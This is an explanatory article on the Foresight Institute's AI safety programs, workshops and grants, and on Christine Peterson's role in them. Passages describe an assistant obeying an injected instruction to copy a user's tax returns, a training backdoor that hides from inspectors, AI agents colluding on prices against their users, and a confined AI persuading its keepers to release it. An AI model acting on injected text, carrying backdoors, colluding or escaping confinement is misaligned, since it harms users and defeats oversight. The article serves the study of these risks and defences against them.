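# The Foresight Institute's AI safety programs and Christine Peterson's part in them

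## From nanotechnology to AI: Christine Peterson and the case for decentralized safety

The Foresight Institute is a small nonprofit in San Francisco that Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler founded in 1986. That year Drexler also published *Engines of Creation*, a book about nanotechnology, by which he meant atomically precise manufacturing, in which machines build products with every atom in a chosen place. He and Peterson had been undergraduates together at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where both were interested in settling space. Peterson saw it as a way around overpopulation and scarce resources. She told Wiblin (2017), in *Christine Peterson on the ’80s futurist movement and its lessons*, that many space activists later moved to nanotechnology, partly because chemistry costs far less than rockets. She worked an ordinary job for about five years to help get Drexler's book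 written. The institute set out to tell the public about the technology's medical and environmental promise and its military dangers, at a time when prominent scientists doubted that it could work.

Foresight now also gives grants, prizes and fellowships in AI, longevity, neurotechnology and space. In the same interview, Peterson explained the turn to AI by saying that twenty or thirty years earlier nobody could tell whether nanotechnology or AI would come first, but by 2017 most people were betting on AI because so much money had gone into it. Anyone planning for nanotechnology would therefore have to deal first with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. Foresight is distinctive in the AGI debate for preferring multipolar scenarios, futures in which many AI systems and institutions hold power and none controls the rest. Peterson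 and two colleagues set out the reasoning in a 2017 paper, basing most of it on a view about computer security.

### Peterson's posts at Foresight

Peterson has been president of Foresight more than once. A press release carried by Nanotechnology Now described her as a "former President" in August 2004, when Foresight appointed Scott Mize. She seems to have held the post again at some point between 2005 and 2009, since SVOD's biography, *Christine Peterson*, lists her as president under the name the organization used in those years, Foresight Nanotech Institute. J. Storrs Hall, a writer on nanotechnology and machine ethics, became president in February 2009. Peterson may have served another term after his, since an undated biography on World Transformed lists her as president of "Foresight Institute." *Christine Peterson on Nanotechnology* (Danaylov, 2013) describes her as past president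 of Foresight and chief executive of Health Activator by February 2013. She was Foresight's projects director in 2017 and a senior fellow by March 2025.

Peterson's position changed again in the autumn of 2026. Allison Duettmann, who joined Foresight in 2015, was its president and chief executive until October 2026 and now sits on its board, according to Foresight Institute's *Allison Duettmann*. In May 2026, Peterson was listed under "Oversight", among the people who govern the institute. By late November, Foresight Institute's *About* page listed her on the staff as interim president and no longer under "Oversight", which suggests that she is not currently on the board. Foresight gives no reason there for these changes.

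Duettmann directed the grants, fellowships and prizes, and helped start the AI safety grant program. Peterson wrote, spoke and brought people together. According to a description of the Foresight Institute's *Christine Peterson* podcast episode, she also led the technical workshops and the Feynman Prizes in nanotechnology. She has been in charge of the AI programs only since Duettmann stepped down.

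Outside Foresight, Peterson serves on the advisory board of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to Global Healthspan Policy Institute's *Christine L. Peterson*. MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superhuman AI, lists her on its own site without stating her role. The connection is slightly surprising because the 2017 paper argues against the approach of MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, though the authors thank him for his comments on it.

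Her recent talks at Vision Weekend, Foresight's recurring general conference on future technologies, reveal less about her views on AI. She spoke on "Keeping the Future on Track" in the United States in 2024 and in Puerto Rico in 2025, and on "Foresight: First 40 Years, Next 40 Years" in London in June 2026. Foresight has posted the recordings, but none of the titles mentions AI. A March 2025 panel at another conference is a better guide. According to Funding the Commons' *Christine Peterson*, she, Miller and others discussed what beneficial multipolar AI futures might look like and how people could build for them.

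### Why the 2017 paper distrusts a single controller

In their 2017 paper *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Mark S. Miller and Duettmann offered options for reducing catastrophic risks from technology. Miller, the most technical of the three, worked on computer security at Google. They did not claim to have one coherent strategy, and their proposals range from operating systems to the ownership of outer space. Throughout the paper, they maintain that the remedies should not put anyone in overall control and that none of them will work on insecure computers.

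The case against central control is partly historical. Peterson and her co-authors write that political philosophers asked for centuries who should rule, and made progress only when they asked whether there had to be a single ruler. Karl Popper made this point in 1945, and Peterson and her colleagues apply it to two of the best-known writers on AI risk, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Both had worried about one AI system outgrowing all others and concluded that its makers must give it the right goals. Peterson and her co-authors argue that this amounts to designing a benevolent dictator. It also makes safety depend on very hard moral philosophy, because somebody would have to work out what people want, or ought to want, before the technology arrives.

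Their alternative model is the United States Constitution. On this reading, its drafters tried to avoid tyranny rather than write down everyone's interests and maximize them, and they accepted that government would be slow and quarrelsome as a result. The authors call this "depessimizing", or steering away from the worst outcomes without trying to reach the best one. They argue that the Constitution kept most of its integrity for its first 150 years, and cite the Swiss and British constitutions as further successes.

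The history supports the modest claim that divided power can last. It is weaker evidence of how often divided power lasts, because the authors pick arrangements that survived and do not systematically examine those that collapsed. They also acknowledge the difficulty that nobody knows as much about AGI as the American drafters knew about human nature and past governments.

### Why computer security comes first

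The paper treats present dangers as smaller versions of future ones. Biological weapons are molecular machines, so a world safe from advanced nanotechnology would also be safe from them. Likewise, a world safe from AGI would have to be safe from cyberattack.

The argument depends mostly on the second comparison. Even if the first AGI were confined to a perfectly sealed computer, the authors argue, knowledge of how to build such systems would spread, and somebody would eventually release one. Only the enforcement mechanisms of other computer systems could then hold it to agreed rules, and those mechanisms are no more secure than the hardware and software they run on. Decentralized safety needs secure hardware and software more than most approaches do, because many parties can check one another only if each can keep the others from seizing its machines.

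Peterson told Wiblin that she expected software to be able to search automatically for security flaws within two or three years, well before AGI, and that she saw this as a threat to supplies of food, water and electricity. She called it a catastrophic risk but not an existential one. When Wiblin asked whether Microsoft and Apple could just patch the flaws, Peterson compared their systems to a rusting pail, in which a new hole opens as soon as you mend the last, and said people would have to move to operating systems designed for security from the start. She also passed on a proposal, from someone she declined to name, that the National Security Agency should announce a date ten years away on which it would publish every vulnerability it holds.

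According to the paper, most of the necessary techniques have existed since the 1960s and 1970s, but companies lack a reason to adopt them. A young company gains little from unusual security because attackers prefer bigger targets. By the time it becomes a big target, it has enough money to manage its insecurity and too much existing code to start again. The paper also argues that a security mechanism is very unlikely to spread if it reduces performance by even 3 percent. Even a major breach might not help, because frightened managers would probably put still more effort into the familiar methods that had just failed.

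They propose a "genetic takeover", a term from biology for a new system that grows up inside an old one and eventually replaces it, as personal computers did with mainframes. For secure software, they look to projects such as seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls access to a machine's resources) whose developers proved its security mathematically. They also hope that blockchains will lead to more secure software, since thieves constantly attack blockchain software and nobody covers the losses. Their own example shows how far off that was in 2017. Hackers had taken $60 million worth of cryptocurrency from the DAO, a program running on the Ethereum blockchain, by exploiting a bug in the program rather than in Ethereum itself.

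The authors say their most urgent recommendation by far is to rebuild the software of the American electric grid around capabilities.

### Least authority and object capabilities

The principle of least authority is the security rule that a program should get only the access it needs for its task. One way to enforce it is with object capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and grant the right to use it. The computer scientists Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described the underlying idea in 1966.

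An AI assistant on an ordinary desktop computer runs with all of its user's permissions, even if the user has only asked it to correct the spelling in one letter. When the assistant requests the letter by name, the operating system checks whether *the user* may open that file. The same check would let the assistant open the user's tax returns, delete the photo folder or send the contents of either to a stranger. If the letter contains a hidden instruction to copy the tax returns and the assistant obeys it, the operating system will allow the copying because the user has permission to open that file.

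Under object capabilities, the assistant starts with no access to any files or connections. When the user picks the letter, the system gives the assistant a reference to only that file. The assistant cannot guess or construct a reference to the tax returns, and knowing the file's name gives it no access. It also cannot send anything out unless someone has given it a reference to a network connection. The hidden instruction may still fool the assistant, but the assistant can do very little as a result.

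This is also the best argument for the paper's boldest technical claim, that formal security does not depend on the attacker's intelligence. An assistant holds exactly the same reference however intelligent it is.

The assistant can still ruin the letter, or insert a false sentence that the user then signs. Under least authority, an assistant whose task needs the whole mailbox and the network gets access to both, and can misuse both. It may also persuade the user to grant it more. Bostrom had warned that a confined superintelligence might persuade its keepers to let it out. Peterson and colleagues reply only that such gullibility does not seem plausible to them, an assumption on which much of their argument depends, and that experiments could help measure it.

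Hardware is another weak point, which the paper covers in more detail. The seL4 proof holds only if the chip works as its design specifies, and a manufacturer could have built in a backdoor. The paper describes a fix, an open processor design laid out at random on each programmable chip, but concedes that it would be at least ten times too slow for anyone to adopt.

Least authority therefore limits the damage an untrustworthy program can do, but it doesn't make the program trustworthy. The paper accounts for this by listing control of a program's permissions as only one of six ways to keep an agent aligned with the person it works for. The others are choosing the agent carefully, inspecting its internals, explaining the request well, rewarding cooperation and monitoring results. Each can be broken on its own, but the paper predicts that the combination will be much stronger.

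### What the authors propose for nanotechnology and AGI

With nanotechnology, the authors worry more about deliberate attacks than accidents. Satellites can spot much of what goes into a nuclear weapon, but a small laboratory could produce a nanotechnology weapon, so detecting it would take monitoring on the scale of a surveillance state. To avoid giving officials that power, the authors prefer a network of automatic monitors that watch one another and reveal nothing to any human unless an agreed tripwire is crossed. A working version could grow into what Drexler called an active shield, a defensive system that detects and responds to attacks. Its designers would work in the open, and all parties would switch it on at the same time.

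Peterson and her colleagues acknowledge a gap in their plan. Whoever could deploy first might strike first, if only for fear that a rival would. "We see no simple answer to this challenge," they write. They don't address a second problem. They say the finished shield would hold an effective monopoly of force. Even if many parties shared control of it, everyone would still live under one system of enforcement, and a flaw common to all the monitors would affect everyone.

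On AGI, the paper starts from the idea that civilization is already a superintelligence. It solves problems no individual could, it consists of people and machines making requests of each other, and it has no overall goal. Because people enter voluntary exchanges only when they expect to gain, civilization tends, imperfectly, toward changes that help some and hurt nobody, which economists call Pareto improvements. The paper favors strengthening that tendency over replacing it with a designed goal, and recommends that new AI systems join civilization as separate participants working for many different people.

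The picture is most persuasive if AI improves gradually. The authors agree with Bostrom, however, that a sudden takeoff, in which one system leaps ahead and takes over, is both more likely and more dangerous. For that case, they argue briefly that if people can give the first AGI the right goal, they should also be able to stop it from taking over, and could use the same breakthrough to deploy many systems at once.

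This does not follow. Even if a single laboratory can solve the technical problem of setting one system's goal, getting rivals to deploy together while one of them is ahead is a political problem. It raises the same fear of a first strike that the authors could not resolve for nanotechnology.

The paper also assumes that many AI systems, once deployed, would mostly find it worthwhile to cooperate with people. As evidence, it cites corporations and governments, which it treats as superintelligences that civilization has already absorbed. But those institutions are made up of human beings, who need wages and can go to prison. The paper also says little about collusion, in which AI systems cooperate against the interests of the people they serve. Humans would then lose power even though it remained spread among many machines.

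The last step is economic and more carefully argued. The authors concede that civilization serves people only while they have something to trade. Once AGI can do any job better, human skill may be worth little or nothing while capital earns enormous returns, which would leave out people without capital. The authors therefore revive Drexler's proposal for an "Inheritance Day", on which everyone alive receives an equal, tradable share of the unclaimed resources of space. Most of each share would be held in trust at first, to protect people from foolish early bargains. Nobody would lose existing property, which might soften political opposition. The authors admit that nobody knows how to define an equal share of the universe. They also don't explain why far more capable machines, or their owners, would keep honoring the titles, beyond a general reliance on secure institutions and active shields.

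### From the paper to *Gaming the Future*

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann later developed these ideas in *Gaming the Future: Technologies for Intelligent Voluntary Cooperation*, a book that Foresight published and made free to read online. The paper began with catastrophes and presented voluntary exchange as part of the remedy. The book is about voluntary cooperation itself and the technologies that could extend it, first among people and then to AI systems. Foresight gave its program on computing, cryptography and AI a similar name, Intelligent Cooperation. By the March 2025 panel, the discussion had moved on to open-source models, decentralized training and an economy of AI agents. The organizers called the result they hoped for "Paretotopian", a word based on the same economic idea that Peterson, Miller and Duettmann had used in 2017.

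## Workshops and conferences on AI, 2017 to 2026

In August 2017, a few months after presenting their paper, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann discussed its central idea with people who had reasons to doubt it, at a Foresight strategy meeting in San Francisco. About twenty researchers and policy specialists attended, from organizations including OpenAI, Google Brain, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Foresight held similar meetings in 2018 and 2019. From 2022 it ran technical workshops, where cryptographers and AI researchers mostly designed projects instead of drafting advice for governments. Foresight did not abandon policy entirely, and in 2026 it co-hosted a meeting about democracy.

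### The strategy meetings of 2017 to 2019

Foresight called the 2017 meeting because some researchers had begun to expect AGI sooner than before. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, 2017) reports that participants' estimates of the time until AGI ran from zero to eighty years. The zero came partly from people who held, like Peterson and her co-authors, that civilization is already a superintelligence. Many participants put substantial probability on AGI within 25 years, and the group took even five to ten years seriously. They were skeptical of all these estimates, partly because people in a small field repeat one another's guesses until the guesses look like independent evidence. Duettmann concluded that safety work should hold up whether AGI comes early or late.

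Participants disagreed about whether a multipolar world would be safer. Some argued that it would be stable only if defense always beat attack. If progress were uneven, each party would sometimes hold a brief advantage in attack and, knowing that its rivals would later hold one too, would have a reason to strike while it could. Peterson and her co-authors had left the same problem unresolved for nanotechnology. Others objected that a single leader would provoke its rivals, perhaps into using nuclear weapons.

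One proposed remedy was a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically. Countries that promised not to race for AGI could enter a contract that would release a country's national secrets if it broke the promise, so that cheating would hurt a country more than it helped. But a bug or a hacker could release the secrets of a country that had kept its word. The contract would also need a reliable way to detect cheating, and the participants thought software much harder to monitor than hardware.

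In a Foresight survey, 72 percent of respondents chose coordination, especially between the great powers, as the topic for 2018. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues (2020) explained that problems of ethics, security and technical alignment all take time to solve, and that developers can give one another that time by coordinating. They recommended starting with small, concrete matters. For instance, they expected China to test fully driverless zones about five years before the United States, which could then learn from Chinese experience with liability and safety. Contacts over driverless cars might help in a later crisis, but they would not reduce the advantage either government saw in reaching AGI first.

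Participants at the June 2019 meeting looked for specific ways to cooperate. Brian Tse of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI favored partnerships between Chinese and foreign laboratories because they might survive tension between governments. Pindar Wong, who worked on smart contracts in Hong Kong, wanted AI chips to issue tokens as evidence of the training they performed. A sudden jump in tokens would alert everyone that someone was pulling ahead.

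Peterson, Miller and Duettmann led a session on their draft of *Gaming the Future*. The economist Robin Hanson led another, on what could go wrong in the decentralized world they hoped for. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, 2019) lists the group's questions, including whether people would lose influence among many AI systems and whether competition might, over generations, destroy what humans value. Both could happen without any one system seizing power. The group left the questions open and recommended further research.

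Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, warned that capable project leaders were harder to find than ideas, volunteers or even money. A meeting his institute held that year had produced more than two dozen project ideas, and at least a dozen still had no clear leader or home. The same shortage would affect Foresight's later workshops, which produced new project proposals every year.

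### Cryptographers join in 2022

Foresight ran a series of online seminars in 2021. In October 2022, Miller chaired a two-day workshop at the San Francisco offices of Fifty Years, an investment firm. Attendees included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and several cryptocurrency companies, as well as Gernot Heiser of the seL4 project. After short talks, the guests split into seven groups. Each group wrote a proposal addressing the same set of questions, such as what was new in its approach and how to tell whether it had worked.

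*Foresight Crypto, AI, and Security Workshop*, by Duettmann and King, describes a wide range of proposals. One group suggested that couples and colleagues settle disagreements by putting dollar values on what they want. Miller's group proposed the Norm Hardy Prize, named after a computer security pioneer, which would pay $10,000 a year for software in which the easy action is also the secure one. The prize addresses a weakness in the 2017 paper, because object capabilities protect users only if they understand what access they are granting.

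A third group planned a Windfall Trust to hold extraordinary AI profits for all of humanity and pay them out as a basic income, starting with the poorest. The trust has a similar purpose to Drexler's Inheritance Day, but it depends on companies promising the money in advance. In 2019, Aguirre had listed both the promise and the trust among his unfinished projects. The 2022 group thought a prototype would take a year and about $100,000, if lawyers worked for free.

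### Zero-knowledge proofs

The most technical group worked on "ZK ML", which combines machine learning with zero-knowledge proofs. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A common illustration uses a red ball, a green ball and a color-blind friend who can't tell them apart. You want to convince her that the colors differ without telling her which ball is which. She takes one in each hand, puts her hands behind her back and either swaps the balls or leaves them alone. Then she shows them to you, and you tell her whether she swapped. If the balls were the same color, you could only guess, and you would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. Your friend ends up convinced, but you have told her only whether she swapped the balls,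 which she already knew.

The example has the three properties that cryptographers require. An honest prover succeeds (completeness), a cheat almost always fails (soundness), and the person checking learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement (zero knowledge). For long computations, engineers use a SNARK, a single short proof that replaces the back-and-forth and that anyone can check later. A SNARK turns the steps of a program into a system of equations, and the prover shows that she knows a solution without disclosing it. At the workshop, Chhi'mèd Künzang of Protocol Labs described SNARKs that verify other SNARKs, so that one short proof can cover a long chain of calculations.

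An AI laboratory could use such a proof to show that its model scored 90 percent on a safety test without revealing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The laboratory would first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, then prove that the model with that fingerprint earned the score. The technique appeals to Foresight because rivals could check one another this way without trusting a central inspector.

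The proof would establish only that the laboratory ran that test on that model and reported the score correctly. The test might be a poor one, or the laboratory might have a more dangerous model that it never fingerprinted. Producing the proof also takes far more computation than running the model. The 2022 group hoped to have verified evaluations within six to twelve months. Its larger aim was to train models jointly on private data with nobody in charge, which it expected to take years.

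### The 2023 workshop at the Internet Archive

Peterson, Duettmann and Miller chaired the next workshop, on July 10 and 11, 2023, at the Internet Archive in San Francisco. They invited sixty researchers, engineers and funders and asked them how cryptography and security could help people cooperate, and how to extend the same tools to AI systems. According to *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023), the guests heard talks, then formed working groups around problems the speakers had raised, and everyone could vote for the most promising projects. Foresight also encouraged them to apply for its new AI safety grants.

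Jan Leike presented OpenAI's Superalignment project. He did not expect existing training methods to keep a superintelligent system in line with human intentions, so his team planned to build an automated alignment researcher. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI had promised the project 20 percent of its computing power. The project lasted less than a year. Leike left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Kipply Chen of Anthropic was also hopeful and expected alignment to advance faster than AI's capabilities.

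Matjaz Leonardis of Oxford gave a talk about back doors. Someone training a model to judge loan applications, for example, could make it approve applications that contain a secret alteration. Leonardis had found a way to hide such a back door in choices that look random during training. His result weakens one of the six safeguards in the 2017 paper, inspecting an agent's internals, because an inspector may find nothing suspicious.

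### Delegation games

Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems, spoke about delegation games, in which several people each give a task to an AI agent and the agents then interact. He distinguished control problems, in which an agent has the wrong aims or cannot achieve the right ones, from cooperation problems, in which the agents together produce a poor result.

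Suppose two people each ask their own AI assistant to book a doctor's appointment through the same overloaded website. Each assistant can either send one request and wait or flood the site with hundreds. The numbers below show how well each person does, with the first person's result listed first.

| | Second assistant waits | Second assistant floods |
|---|---|---|
| **First assistant waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
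| **First assistant floods** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first assistant gets more for its owner by flooding, whatever the second does. Its owner gets 4 instead of 3 if the second doesn't flood, and 1 instead of 0 if it does. The second faces the same choice, so both flood and each owner gets 1. This is the game's only equilibrium, meaning an outcome that neither assistant can improve for its owner by changing only its own behavior. The owners get 2 in total, but could have had 6. Hammond suggested measuring such losses with the "price of anarchy", the best possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, which here is 6/2 = 3. Better control of the assistants would not help, because each is already loyal and competent.

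If the website penalizes flooding so that an assistant that floods alone earns 2 instead of 4, waiting becomes the best reply to waiting, but flooding is still the best reply to flooding. The game then has a good equilibrium and a bad one, and the price of anarchy remains 3 because it is calculated from the bad one. The owners' welfare depends on which equilibrium the assistants reach. Hammond also discussed this problem, which is called equilibrium selection.

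The example fits poorly with the 2017 paper's view that voluntary dealings tend to leave people better off. Both owners chose to use an assistant, and both assistants served them faithfully. Rules like the website's penalty can improve the result, but somebody has to design and enforce them. Hammond and two co-authors later wrote a paper on the subject.

### The three winning projects

Hammond also called collusion a challenge, and one of the winning groups worked on it. Its members proposed cataloguing the ways AI systems might collude, running simulations to find the conditions that encourage collusion, and then looking for ways to remove them. They suspected that private communication channels and lasting identities were among these conditions. They also suggested giving agents more varied goals, regularly replacing some agents, and adding others as supervisors. The project addressed a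 subject that Peterson and her co-authors had said little about in 2017.

The group recognized that its remedies might prevent useful cooperation. For example, a measure that stops agents from using lasting identities to build up a shared history would also stop them from building up a reputation, which makes it easier for people and machines to trust them. Another group at the same workshop was trying to make online identities more secure. The group also recognized that tools for detecting collusion could be used for surveillance.

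The personal assistant group wanted AI that could use detailed knowledge of its user without exposing her data. It considered adapting an existing model on the user's device, or training a new one with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the result. Differential privacy suits a model trained on many people's data, but it cannot make an assistant personal by itself because it restricts what the model can learn about each person. Adapting a model on the device is therefore the more natural choice, though the user must then keep that device secure. In 2019, Foresight's guests had discussed similar assistants as "fiduciaries", agents with a duty to act in their user's interest.

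The remaining winner used AI to turn articles, podcasts and videos into maps of how the claims in an argument support or contradict each other. The group already had a proof of concept and thought the maps could help people make decisions and help AI systems reason. For the time being, it left out estimates of how likely each claim was, because it wanted to collect the relevant claims before judging whether they were true.

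Some other ideas from 2023 continued in a different form. Keenan Pepper, who had proposed safe test environments for agents whose own workings are part of the world they act in, had a Foresight grant for this work by spring 2024. One working group had tried to define the boundaries between individuals precisely enough for machines to respect them. In February 2024 Christopher Lakin, who had attended the workshop, brought 13 researchers to Austin to study the same question. Evan Miyazono, who had presented a design for controllable AI while at Protocol Labs, returned in 2024 with related work from Atlas Computing.

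### Open or closed models at Vision Weekend

Hammond also joined a 2023 panel at Foresight's Vision Weekend France with Divya Siddarth, Stuart Armstrong and others. According to Foresight Institute, they debated whether developers should release powerful AI openly. Open release gives many more people access to dangerous tools, but it also lets the public collaborate and build systems that counter malicious ones. Both effects come from spreading power, so a developer who generally favors decentralization still has to decide which models to release. The panelists also worried about government control of AI and data, and considered whether blockchains could support AI systems run without a central authority.

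### Engineering and central control in 2024

In May 2024, sixty people attended a workshop on cryptography, security and multipolar AI at the Salesforce Tower in San Francisco. There, Keri Warr, a security engineer at Anthropic, proposed making models harder to steal by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. Large models take up terabytes, and a small piece is of little use to a thief. At 10 gigabytes a day, copying a two-terabyte model would take 200 days. Like least authority, the limit works no matter how clever the attacker is, though it would not stop someone from physically taking the disks.

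Two of the seven working groups pursued similar ideas. One designed a platform on which an evaluator could run a secret test on a secret model. It used secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Warr and six others proposed AI tools that would find and patch flaws in open-source software. Peterson had compared such patching to mending a rusting pail, but this group hoped that AI could patch flaws faster than attackers could find them.

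Other participants wanted more central control. Aguirre argued that governments should regulate AI through the limited supply of chips and build in ways to enforce the rules, much as Apple can disable a stolen iPhone. According to the Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* (2024), Lisa Thiergart of MIRI and four others went further, proposing that the riskiest models run only at an international computing center in a neutral location, under a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Peterson and her co-authors had argued against this kind of authority in 2017. Some specialists who took multipolar scenarios seriously apparently still wanted a central body for the most dangerous systems.

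### From brains to ballots, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Foresight held a workshop on brain-computer interfaces, AGI and whole brain emulation (a detailed software model of a brain that would reproduce its behavior). The organizers hoped neurotechnology could help with the dangers of AI as well as with medicine. In 2026 Foresight returned to its older theme with the *Secure & Sovereign AI Workshop*, where Duettmann gave a talk called "Sovereign Compute Starts at Home".

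On July 5, 2026, Foresight and the Cooperative AI Foundation held Supercooperation, a workshop in Seoul on how AI could strengthen democracy. About fifty people attended, including AI researchers and people who build tools for public debate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026) describes several of these tools. Team Mirai, a Japanese party that won eleven seats in the lower house that February, lets citizens describe a problem to a chatbot, which asks questions and drafts a policy. If enough citizens support the draft, the party may submit it to the legislature. Habermolt, a system from Singapore, builds an agent that argues for its user in online debates. It is close to a working delegation game. Users keep some control by reading and correcting what their agents wrote, but there is no guarantee that the agents will reach a good agreement.

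Participants mostly thought AI worked best in narrow roles, helping people express their views and understand a debate. They were less hopeful about subjects on which people want opposite things. Team Mirai takes no position on those and puts them to a direct vote. In a poll at the end, participants agreed most widely with a prediction that political incentives would defeat most of today's AI tools for cooperation. The group was small and self-selected, but it included people who make such tools.

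David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that those incentives might get worse. As AI gets better at running companies and governments, he said, competition will push these institutions to remove people from decisions, and a government that answers to its citizens will fall behind one that puts growth first. This is the loss of influence that Hanson's group had asked about in 2019, and it could happen even if power stayed divided among many institutions. A member of the Cooperative AI Foundation pointed out that Malthus had also predicted disaster, but synthetic fertilizer proved him wrong. Duvenaud still put the chance of a good outcome at about one in five.

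## Grants, fellowships and AI Nodes, 2023 to 2026

In August 2023, a month after the Internet Archive workshop, Foresight opened a grant program that could fund projects like those the workshop's guests had been designing. The yearly budget grew from about $1 million to about $5 million in 2025. It fell to about $3 million in 2026, when Foresight tied most of its grants to two shared workplaces called AI Nodes. The table gives the terms Foresight announced.

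| Call | Yearly budget | Typical grant | Focus areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $1–1.2 million | None announced | Security and cryptography, multipolar scenarios, neurotechnology |
| November 2024 | $1.5–2 million | None announced | The same three, plus automated research and forecasting |
| 2025 | $4.5–5.5 million | $10,000 to over $300,000 | The same four |
| AI Nodes, to mid-2026 | About $3 million | $10,000–100,000 | Seven areas, including longevity and nanotechnology |
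| Closed October 31, 2026 | None announced | $30,000–100,000 | Local compute, coordination and accountability, science |

### The first round

Foresight chose three subjects it thought others had neglected, two of which continued the work of the 2017 paper. Grants for security and cryptography would help protect AI systems and let rival laboratories check each other's promises. Grants for multipolar scenarios would pay for game theory and simulations of many agents, including work on preventing collusion. Foresight also offered to fund people to investigate why one of these subjects might be a poor choice.

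Foresight gave $440,000 to its first ten projects, often paying only the minimum an applicant had requested. It turned away twelve others that it considered worth funding but could not afford. In an appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly, Foresight asked for up to $3 million more, of which 20 percent would go to administration. It said the program could fail if the projects were worse than expected, or if they succeeded in areas that turned out to matter little to AI safety.

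### Why brain emulation counts as AI safety

The second worry applies most to neurotechnology, which has the least obvious connection to AI safety. Nobody knows how to reliably give a machine values that people would accept. Whole brain emulation might avoid the problem by copying a mind that already has human values. Foresight hoped that more money could speed up the technology enough that human-like software would exist when AGI arrived, and could either work with it or compete against it. Brain-computer interfaces serve a similar purpose, but would strengthen living people instead.

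Because mapping a brain in detail is slow and expensive, Foresight also funds "lo-fi" emulation, which predicts what an organism will do from records of its behavior and sometimes its neural activity. In 2023 it gave the example of filming a laboratory mouse throughout its life and training a model on the video, without any brain data.

Much of the original argument doesn't apply to this shortcut. A faithful emulation might deserve trust because it reproduces the brain that human values come from, but a model trained only on behavior reproduces what observers happened to record, much as a language model reproduces human writing. It could act quite differently in a new situation. Even a faithful emulation would copy a person's faults as well as their values, and whoever owned the software could run thousands of copies, which is a problem for Foresight because it wants power to stay spread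 out.

Timing may be a bigger problem. Foresight considers the work urgent because AGI may come soon, but that would also leave less time to emulate a brain. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, more than 600,000 times as many.

A wiring diagram also isn't an emulation, since it doesn't record how the neurons behave. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats recording brain activity and mapping brain structure as separate tasks, then covers the methods for building an emulation from both. Foresight Institute announced in November 2025 that it had funded this report, although the title page names only the Fieldcrest Foundation as its funder. Schons is also on Foresight's list of grantees.

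### A fourth area and a larger budget

In November 2024 Foresight Institute added automated research and forecasting to the areas it funds, so that AI could speed up the research needed for safe AGI. But software that reads papers, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments can also help people build more powerful AI. According to its *November 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute had distributed $1.5 million in AI safety grants that year.

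The 2025 budget was about three times as large. By the middle of the year, Foresight had listed 39 kinds of project it wanted within its four areas, and it held proposals for anything else to a much higher standard.

Foresight refused to fund general alignment research. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) explained that many funders already focused on aligning AI systems. Foresight preferred to support human capabilities, automated research, and the security and rules that people and AI systems need in order to cooperate.

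The argument is about where an extra dollar does the most good, so it could be right even if alignment is the most important problem. But a neglected subject isn't necessarily a useful one, as Foresight had acknowledged on Manifund. The boundary with alignment was also blurred, because Foresight would fund work that used brain data to make AI models behave more safely, which most people would call alignment research.

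### How Foresight reviews proposals

Foresight's staff check whether proposals fit the call, then send the stronger ones to technical advisors. In its 2025 request for proposals, Foresight promised at least three advisors and a 15-minute interview. Its *Guidelines and Policies* (May 2025) does not specify how many advisors and makes the interview optional.

Reviewers consider how far a project could reduce existential risk, whether the team can carry it out, and whether it can produce something concrete within one to three years. They favor high-risk projects with large potential benefits. Grants can cover overheads of up to 10 percent of direct research costs. Grantees must report on their progress, twice a year under the 2025 rules. Most unsuccessful applicants get no individual feedback.

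Successful applicants must disclose any connection to Foresight before they receive money. The rule matters because the institute's speakers, advisors and grantees come from overlapping groups. Mark Miller, a senior fellow who has chaired several workshops, is listed as a grantee under the name of Agoric, a software company. Two of the people overseeing Foresight in May 2026 were Dean Tribble, also of Agoric, and Sonia Arrison of 100 Plus Capital, one of the program's funders.

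Another listed grantee is Naomi Brockwell of the Ludlow Institute. Peterson advises the institute, although an undated Foresight Institute biography doesn't include that role among her advisory positions. The list of grantees doesn't include amounts, and Foresight's published rules for applicants don't cover whether a reviewer with ties to an applicant must step aside.

### Pricing agents that avoid competing

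Some of the most detailed results from work that Foresight supported concern collusion. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), Matthew Riemer of the Montreal research institute Mila and his colleagues, who thank Foresight, describe a simulated market with two competing sellers. The sellers were copies of a small open model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers. They set prices for 300 rounds and could not talk to each other. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times.

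Each unit cost $1 to make. If both sellers competed as hard as they could, they would charge about $1.47 and each earn $22.30 per round. If they acted as a single monopoly, they would charge about $1.93 and each earn $33.75. The researchers measured collusion by how far profits rose from the first figure toward the second:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

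When told only to maximize profit, each agent earned an average of $27.36. The profit gain was (27.36 − 22.30) / (33.75 − 22.30), or 0.44. The agents started near the competitive price and gradually raised their prices without any agreement.

| Instruction or intervention | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximize profit and collude | $1.78 | 0.61 |
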